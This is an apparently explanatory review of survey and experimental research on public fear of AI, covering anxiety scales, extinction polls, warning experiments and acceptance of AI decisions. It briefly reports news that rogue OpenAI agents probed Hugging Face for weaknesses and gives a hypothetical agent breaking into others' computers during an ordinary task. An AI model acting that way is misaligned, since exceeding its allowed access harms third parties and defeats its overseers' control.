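In the Turkish survey, people who used AI were more anxious about it than people who did not, averaging 3.82 on general AI anxiety against 3.60. They were also more suspicious of surveillance and more inclined to think that society overlooks the consequences of AI, but they were more willing to learn about it. All these differences were small, at most 0.29 of a standard deviation.

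Women scored higher than men on technoparanoia and willingness to learn, while men were more uncomfortable dealing with AI directly. Age made no significant difference on any dimension, although Uğur and Dursun had expected generations to differ.

Comparing this many groups on nine dimensions will produce some differences by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. One result that remained significant was that people who had used AI for four or five years were more anxious about job replacement than people in their first year. Fear of machine revolt was 0.6 points higher among people with six or more years of use than among beginners, but this difference was not significant after the correction, and only 55 people had used AI for that long. Uğur and Dursun still cite it in their discussion as a sign that experience intensifies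 fear of AI autonomy.

Uğur and Dursun also used regression to predict general AI anxiety from the other scores. Technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness had the largest positive coefficients, while self-efficacy and willingness to learn had negative ones. They conclude that confidence and learning protect people from anxiety, and recommend training in AI.

The published figures do not support this conclusion well, because they are inconsistent with one another. Before any adjustment, the correlation between willingness to learn and anxiety was +0.61, so people who were more willing to learn about AI tended to be more anxious. Adjusting for other traits can reverse such a link only if those traits overlap heavily with willingness to learn, and the researchers report very little overlap. The *F* value for the whole regression is also wrong. With 10 predictors explaining 51.2 percent of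 the variance among 1,151 people, it should be (0.512 / 10) / (0.488 / 1,140), or about 120, but the published value is 46. These problems do not affect the group averages, which don't depend on the regression.

The survey is cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered it only once, so no analysis of the answers can establish causes. Using AI may make people anxious, or anxious people may try AI in order to keep up. An employer who brings in AI may also both make staff use it and make them fear for their jobs. To find out whether anxiety grows as technology changes faster, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several years.

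### Speed and the ability to cope

Fast change could cause more anxiety than slow change even if both ended in the same place. Consider a translator who learns that software can do half of her work. If she can expect to keep the other half for 15 years, she has plenty of time to retrain. If software may take it over within two years, she cannot tell which skills will still be worth anything by the time she has learned them. She also has less time to adapt, and may reasonably conclude that nothing she does will help.

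Protection motivation theory is a standard model of how people respond to threats. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975 to explain reactions to health warnings and later revised it. According to the theory, people judge both the threat and their ability to cope with it. They judge the threat by how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. They judge their ability to cope by whether a given response would work, whether they could carry it out, and what they would have to give up to do so. They are most likely to protect themselves when they judge both the threat and their ability to cope to be high.

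Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) predicts that people who see a serious threat and no good response will try to control their fear because they cannot control the danger. They avoid the subject, deny the problem or make fun of people who raise it. The translator would retrain or campaign for rules on AI if she thought either would work. Otherwise she might stop reading about AI. Faster change can make the threat seem closer and every response seem less useful, so these models predict that it will produce more avoidance as well as more fear.

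The prediction about avoidance is the weaker part. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments on frightening messages, many of them about health. The messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour as intended, more so when they told people how to respond. The researchers did not find that messages without this advice backfired.

British surveys suggest that many people feel poorly equipped to cope with AI. Euronews (2026) reported in May that almost half of the respondents to a King's College London survey would rather avoid AI-based technologies. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that only one in five members of the public in the same survey thought schools and universities were preparing young people well for a world shaped by AI. Witte's model would predict this combination, although the published percentages do not show whether the same people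 gave both answers. Avoiding AI also may not always be a way of escaping fear, since a person who refuses to give a chatbot her medical history is taking a sensible precaution against a leak.

*Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan's earlier survey of the British population, asked whether people felt able to influence AI. Respondents generally felt they had no control over its development. Some cited the power of companies and governments, while others thought that technology takes its own course, which is the determinism Orben describes. Training courses would do little to reduce this kind of helplessness. In the Turkish survey, technoparanoia was even positively correlated with confidence with technology (0.46). This makes sense if people who are good with computers also know that their skills won't stop a government from watching them.

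### Polls on the pace of AI

In late July 2026 the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 American citizens about the pace of AI progress. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (68 percent) and Republicans (56 percent) answered "too quickly".

"Too quickly" can mean several things. Some respondents may think that AI is advancing faster than the law, or faster than they can learn. Someone who dislikes AI altogether would consider any pace too fast. The poll therefore shows that unease about the pace is widespread, but not that speed causes it.

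*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports surveys of national samples of American adults between 2021 and 2023. People saw more threat from AI in 2023 than in 2021, and they expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own, to arrive sooner. A sense of acceleration may have made AI seem more threatening, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so people were also judging more capable systems and reading much more news about them.

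Americans do not seem to be tired of technology in general. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people in February and March 2026, 77 percent said computers had had a positive effect on society, 65 percent said so of the internet and 61 percent of smartphones, but only 29 percent said so of AI and 26 percent of social media. People warmed to the radio over time, but they may not warm to AI just because it becomes familiar. They have used social media for about as long as smartphones, and 53 percent consider its effect on society negative.

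None of these surveys isolates the effect of perceived speed on acceptance, and an experiment that does is hard to find, though it would be easy to design. Researchers could describe a diagnostic program to all respondents, with the same accuracy and safety tests, and tell a random half that it took 20 years to develop and the other half that it took 18 months. Any difference in willingness to use the program would then come from perceived speed. If the description left out the safety tests, respondents might assume that the faster project had been careless, and the experiment would measure the effect of that assumption instead.

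### Science fiction and inherited fears

People who cannot predict how a technology will develop may fall back on stories they already know. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will fulfil their desires, but fear that humans will then no longer need each other. They hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear. For example, a machine that does all the work benefits those who control it, but may make everyone else redundant.

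Stories of machine uprisings are older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out humanity. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, comes from fiction. This origin may explain why the idea spread so easily, but it doesn't make the idea false, so the case for or against the danger has to rest on how AI systems behave.

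Experiments can test whether fiction makes people more fearful. Opponents of autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" in their campaigns, and supporters accuse these opponents of using film imagery to scare the public. Carpenter found in an early survey that the label did not make Americans more opposed to the weapons. She and Kevin Young, a fellow political scientist, then ran a larger test, which they describe on the website Good Authority.

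Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. They varied whether they used the term "killer robots" in the questions. To test whether thinking about fiction affects opinion, they gave half the sample the list of films before the questions on weapons and the other half afterwards. Neither the term nor the order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

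People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just gone through a list of science fiction films. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong. The effect of the list is better evidence that fiction influences these viewers, because the survey randomized the order of the questions. But that effect appeared only among the most devoted fans, who were a small part of the sample. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for keeping the decision to kill away from machines.

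Films can also make people more comfortable with robots. In an experiment by Appel and co-workers, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than people who watched a different film. Clearer understanding was associated with a stronger sense of connection to robots, which in turn predicted greater openness to them, but these two links are correlational because the experiment varied only the choice of film. Dark stories do not necessarily make people feel helpless, either. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it.

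Counting the films a person has seen may miss much of fiction's influence. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, 30 before ChatGPT existed and 30 after. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. One had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it, because its images circulate in jokes and conversation. If this is typical, Carpenter and Young's label may have had no effect partly because everyone already had such images in mind.

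Vicsek and Pinter asked the students what futures they could imagine and, separately, what they expected. The students described terrible futures vividly, often by simply naming a film. The good futures they described were vague, or little more than a smarter home. Few expected the terrible futures to happen as the films showed them. They usually thought films exaggerated a real problem, which might become serious in 100 or 200 years. Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs.

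The interviews are too few, and the students too similar, to show how common these views are. But they suggest that fiction has an effect that questions about fear would not detect. People who associate loss of control with *The Terminator* may expect it only in a distant century, or dismiss a warning about present systems because it sounds like a film plot.

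## Fear of extinction and of losing control over AI

Few of the Budapest students expected machines to destroy humanity as they do in films. Americans sound much more worried when pollsters ask them directly. In September 2026, 73 percent of respondents in one national poll were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 63 percent in another saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Yet in a poll from around the start of June, only 27 percent thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The three results are compatible because the first question was about concern, the second about the level of risk, and the third about whether extinction was likely.

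### What the polls asked

A September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. The wording makes concern easy to express, because it covers anything that "could potentially" happen and refers to a threat to survival rather than extinction itself.

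A Politico poll, conducted online by the London company Public First from September 13 to 15, asked respondents to choose between levels of risk rather than levels of concern. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent of the 2,064 adults considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The newspaper rounded the total up to about two-thirds, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact figure. Both totals count a moderate risk as fear, and excluding the respondents who chose that answer leaves 37 percent.

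YouGov has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This is a stronger statement than Quinnipiac's, and fewer people are concerned about it. In June 2025, 43 percent said they were concerned (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, gives separate figures for liberals and conservatives.

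Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that the online magazine The Argument asked registered voters the more demanding question of whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, so choosing AI left them fewer choices for other causes, such as nuclear war and asteroids.

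| Poll | Sample and date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | 2,064 US adults, September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Politico | Same | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| YouGov | US liberals, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% |
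| YouGov | US conservatives, September 2026 | Same | 44% |
| YouGov | 1,112 US adult citizens, June 27–30, 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| YouGov | 1,128 US adult citizens, August 14–16, 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

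### "Concerned", "a risk" and "likely"

A woman who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity could give different answers to different polls. Her estimate would be in line with expert opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate for an outcome such as extinction, if AI reached human-level intelligence, was also 5 percent. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, since a 5 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million. She could tell Politico that the risk is moderate, or even significant. But she would have to tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The same belief would put her in the 73 percent and the 63 percent but not the 27 percent.

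The word "likely" in a survey question refers only to probability, while concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how easily the person worries. Some respondents may even take a question about concern to mean how upset they would be if humanity ended, and almost anyone would be upset by that.

Other answers in YouGov's 2023 survey, which covered nine possible causes of extinction, show that people can expect a catastrophe without worrying about it. Sixty-two percent of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers do not see the end of the world as bad. For AI, the two figures were almost the same, with 44 percent thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46 percent concerned.

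Naming a cause can raise concern about extinction. Early in the same survey, before any question named a cause, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. YouGov attributes the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed scenario more plausible than a general one that includes it. Concern about AI causing extinction differed from general concern by only three percentage points, which could be chance.

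In two YouGov surveys, 46 percent of respondents were concerned about extinction caused by AI, though only the first survey mentioned other AI risks just beforehand. That survey asked 20,810 adults about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI. Critics objected that this might have alarmed people. YouGov then surveyed 1,000 others without that lead-in and let them answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did.

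More Americans are concerned about AI than scared of it. For YouGov's *AI* (2026), 1,099 Americans picked every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared". The question was about AI in general, so the results don't show how many people are scared of extinction. They do suggest that pollsters who report concern as fear overstate how frightened people are.

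### Politics, age and use

In 2023, YouGov found similar levels of concern about AI causing human extinction among liberals (42 percent) and conservatives (45 percent). By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points before accounting for weighting.

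Concern among Americans as a whole fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in late 2024, according to figures that MarketingProfs published. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and recovered to 43 percent that June.

The split may exist partly because people take cues from politicians. The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. His supporters may have adopted his view, and his opponents may have become more worried partly in reaction to it. No poll cited here tests this explanation, and liberals may have become more worried about AI for reasons unrelated to Trump.

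The size of the political gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The gap is wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered all risks of AI, and the figures count only the strongest answer.

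When YouGov asked people to choose three causes of extinction in August 2025, slightly more Republicans (18 percent) than Democrats (12 percent) picked AI. The difference is small enough to be chance. It may also reflect the limit of three choices. Far more Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (12 percent) picked climate change, so some Democrats who worried about AI may have had no choice left for it.

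In 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people 65 and older. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were concerned, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. As in the Turkish survey, people with more experience of AI were more worried. But young people were probably also the heaviest users, so the percentages cannot separate the effect of age from that of use. Frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

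### AI that acts alone and people who misuse it

AI could threaten human survival while remaining under human control. A terrorist might use it to design a virus, for example, and a respondent who fears this would count among Quinnipiac's 73 percent. In the same survey, Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two percent said neither would harm humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

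Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one fear even if they held both, so the 33 percent includes only people who put autonomous agents first, not everyone who fears them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's question also mentions harm to humanity in general, which could be far less than extinction.

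The two fears have different remedies. People who worry about misuse may want companies to check who their customers are, while those who worry about autonomous agents may want better testing and a reliable way to shut systems down. Some cases belong to both categories, such as an agent that breaks into other people's computers while doing an ordinary job that a person gave it.

Concern about losing control of AI is also common outside the United States. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report this concern at around 60 percent in various polls, including a 2023 British government survey and a June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, respondents rated AI "beyond human control" a higher risk than AI that destroys humanity. People can therefore worry more about losing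 control than about extinction, and polls that cover only extinction will miss some of this worry.

The British and American figures on extinction are hard to compare because the questions differ. On September 10, 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction might call it realistic without expecting it or worrying about it.

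### How much people think about it

Extinction by AI has low salience, meaning that people don't have it much on their minds unless someone raises the subject. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

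These figures imply that voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 25 of the 27 percent who expected extinction left AI off their list, only about 2 percent of all voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 4 of the remaining 73 percent put AI in their top two, or 5 percent. Both shares are approximate because of rounding.

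Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Many people may also think that extinction is centuries away, or that voting could do nothing about it. Others may have answered "likely" without much thought. Asking respondents when they expected extinction to happen would help distinguish between these explanations.

Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about technology. In YouGov's survey from early 2026, 41 percent were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about its effect on personal privacy and 79 percent about its effect on children's development. The June 2025 survey shows the same order for AI specifically. The gap is even larger if only "very concerned" answers are counted, at 63 percent for misleading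 video and audio deepfakes and 16 percent for extinction.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covered the everyday harms people expect from AI but not extinction. In June and July, 69 percent of respondents thought AI would have a negative impact on privacy over the next ten years, 61 percent on children's safety online, 58 percent on jobs and 51 percent on the accuracy of news.

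People also worry more about jobs in society as a whole than about their own. In YouGov's survey from March and April 2026, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

There is less evidence on what people bring up unprompted. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that very few people had searched Google for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists and company heads signed a statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, following news stories about young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search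 data are a rough guide, since people may worry about something without looking it up.

### Experiments on warnings

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from the problems AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this complaint and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi call this claim the distraction hypothesis and tested it in 2024 in three survey experiments with people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

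Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in content.

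Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Each regression coefficient below is the difference that the existential headlines made to the average rating. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *p*-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses.

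| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
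| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading only five headlines made participants think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, at 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as if a quarter of the participants had moved up one point and nobody else had moved.

The distraction hypothesis predicts negative effects on immediate harms. Six of the seven effects are positive, though most of these could be due to chance. The one negative effect is a drop of 0.42 in the judged impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 implies that the results are compatible with effects between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4.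 However, the third experiment had no British participants, so these figures cannot rule out a small distraction effect in Britain.

The experiments test only one version of the distraction hypothesis, because they measure how individuals rate harms. A person can rate every harm at 9 out of 10, but parliaments and newspapers can only address a limited number of issues. Critics are usually worried about this limited public attention, and ratings cannot show whether existential warnings reduce the attention given to other harms.

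In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support this only indirectly, because they measure perceived likelihood and impact rather than worry. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which is unsurprising because biased and false AI output already exists. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

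Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

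This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly. Each message appeared about 15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. For example, a hypothetical message with 1,200 "most" and 500 "least" choices would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often.

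Messages about jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

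Avoidance of death is the least convincing of these reasons. Nuclear war also reminds people of death, but Americans picked it most often as an extinction threat in August 2025. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better in the test than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons are different because people know the images of Hiroshima, and older generations remembered bombed cities. If that is right, the problem with AI extinction is that people find it hard to picture rather than too frightening.

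The test used only three messages per theme, so one bad message could give a whole theme a low score, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. The scores also only compare messages with each other, so they don't show whether a message about jobs or extinction would get anyone to sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper is a guide to mobilising the public for AI regulation. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risk. The test supports that strategy, and they chose the messages it used. They believe that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about it look weak, but a test by researchers without a campaign would be more persuasive.

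The two studies are compatible, because warnings about extinction can make people think a catastrophe is more likely and still be a poor way to get them to act.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

There was much alarming news about AI in the summer and early autumn of 2026. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI. News outlets also reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

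The 73 percent in September 2026 and the 46 percent in April 2023 come from different pollsters who asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether fear rose. Only a question that the same pollster repeats in the same words can show a change, and Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on AI opinion are rare.

When Quinnipiac repeated one such question in September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This suggests that the news did not turn people against AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since someone could become more worried about human survival and still find a chatbot useful for writing emails.

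The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better data, but its last interviews took place on July 19, too early to capture any effect of the September warnings. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, a change well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points over the same months, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

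Other repeated survey questions show that Americans had become more pessimistic about AI before the summer. In YouGov's surveys, the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in the spring of 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, but a comparison between years cannot show which events caused the change. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. That survey will be a useful baseline if Pew repeats the question in the same words.

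In September, a YouGov headline described American concerns as "rising quickly", and YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings in Britain. Concern about extinction among American liberals was also much higher that month than in 2023, but those results are more than three years apart, and liberals may have become more worried long before the summer. To link the rise to the warnings, researchers would need answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after them.

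## How fear affects acceptance of AI in civilian life

In daily life, people accept or refuse AI one use at a time, whereas polls about extinction cover AI as a whole. A man who worries about human survival may happily let a program plan his route to work but object when one decides on his mortgage. His general fear of AI is the same in both cases, but the mortgage decision has higher stakes and is not his to make.

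### Fear of AI in six occupations

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues proposed that people compare the psychological traits a job needs with the traits AI could have, and fear AI more in jobs where it falls short. They tested this by surveying 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, in samples that matched each country's population by age and gender.

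Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated AI "at its full potential" on the same eight traits. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job, again from 0 to 100.

For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's rating was at least as high as the job's requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman thinks a judge needs 95 for fairness and 85 for intelligence, and she thinks AI could reach 70 for fairness and 90 for intelligence. AI meets her standard for intelligence but not for fairness. If it also meets her standard on three of the other six traits, the count is 4 out of 8. The method ignores the size of each gap, so AI that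 misses a requirement by one point counts the same as AI that misses it by 60.

Fear was about one point lower for each additional required trait that a person thought AI matched. Someone who thought AI matched all eight would be expected to score about 8 points lower than someone who thought it matched none. This result supported the researchers' preregistered prediction, but the number of matched traits explained 0.4 percent of the variation in individual answers, so it is of little use for predicting how afraid a particular person will be.

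The count explained much more of the variation in average fear, 40 percent across the 120 combinations of country and job. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, as it did in the German survey of 71 statements about AI. Part of the 40 percent also comes from general differences between the jobs, because the figure fell to 15 percent when Dong and colleagues gave each job its own baseline. The traits people required of a job alone explained 28.5 percent, while their opinion of AI's potential alone explained almost none. What people expect of a doctor or a judge therefore seems to matter more for fear than how capable they think AI is.

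AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17. Fear of AI judges was also consistently higher than the count of traits predicted, possibly because none of the eight traits covers power. A judge can send a defendant to prison, and the defendant cannot choose a different judge, whereas a reader can stop reading a journalist they dislike.

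Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To test whether chance could explain such differences, the researchers built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. The variance between real countries ranged from 13.2 to 37.1 across jobs, compared with 1.0 to 4.2 for the artificial ones. The link between traits and fear did not appear in the expected direction in China, Japan or Turkey, though a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance.

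High fear of AI did not necessarily mean low support for it. India had some of the highest fear in Dong and colleagues' study, yet it had the highest support for AI, at 84.5 percent, in a separate international comparison cited by Biały and colleagues. However, the two studies used different questions and samples, and people in some countries may give higher numbers on any scale. Dong and colleagues also did not measure acceptance, and they asked about AI being a doctor or judge rather than helping one, which many people consider a very different proposal.

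### Choosing AI and being subject to it

Seventy-two percent of American adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50 percent in November 2024, according to Rutgers. But fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own about parole, loans, hiring, college admission or who gets a medical procedure first. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involved at all. For hiring, 34 percent accepted AI as an assistant to a human decision-maker, compared with 26 percent for parole.

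These answers are consistent, because using an AI tool is different from having someone else use one on you. A job applicant can reject any sentence a chatbot suggests for her cover letter, but she can't reject the decision of an employer's screening software. The software saves the employer time, but she is the one harmed if it makes a mistake. Seventy-six percent of the Rutgers respondents thought employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants.

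Acceptance also depends on the task. In a 2018 American experiment that Biały and colleagues describe, people considered algorithms about as fair as human managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Self-interest can also affect these judgements. In another experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it made a prediction in their favour, even if the researchers had described it as biased against a particular group.

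Worry is almost as common among people who use AI every day (48 percent) as among Americans in general (50 percent). One reason is that a chatbot helps people immediately, while many of their worries are about what companies, governments and other people will do with AI. Giving up the chatbot would not protect workers from an employer who wants to automate their jobs. Some people also have little choice, since 31 percent of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI.

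The Annenberg Public Policy Center published separate figures for heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and for people who had not used it at all. The answers on medical research come from February and March 2026 and the rest from June and July.

| Expected effect of AI over the next ten years | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for the United States | 29% | 9% |
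| Negative for the United States | 29% | 54% |
| Positive for medical research | 72% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 57% | 58% |
| Negative for personal privacy | 69% | 68% |

Heavy users saw much more benefit in AI than non-users did but expected just as much harm to jobs and privacy. If people decide whether to use AI mainly by its benefits, as the German research on risk and benefit suggests, use can spread without reducing these fears. Ninety-one percent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of non-users, and much of that news was alarming. Improvements that make AI more useful can also make it more threatening, so use and worry can rise together over time without either causing the other.

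### Familiarity and self-selection

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) examined whether familiarity affected support for four technologies that operate with little or no human oversight. They surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before chatbots were common. Respondents rated their support from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), so 2.5 is the midpoint.

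| Average support | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
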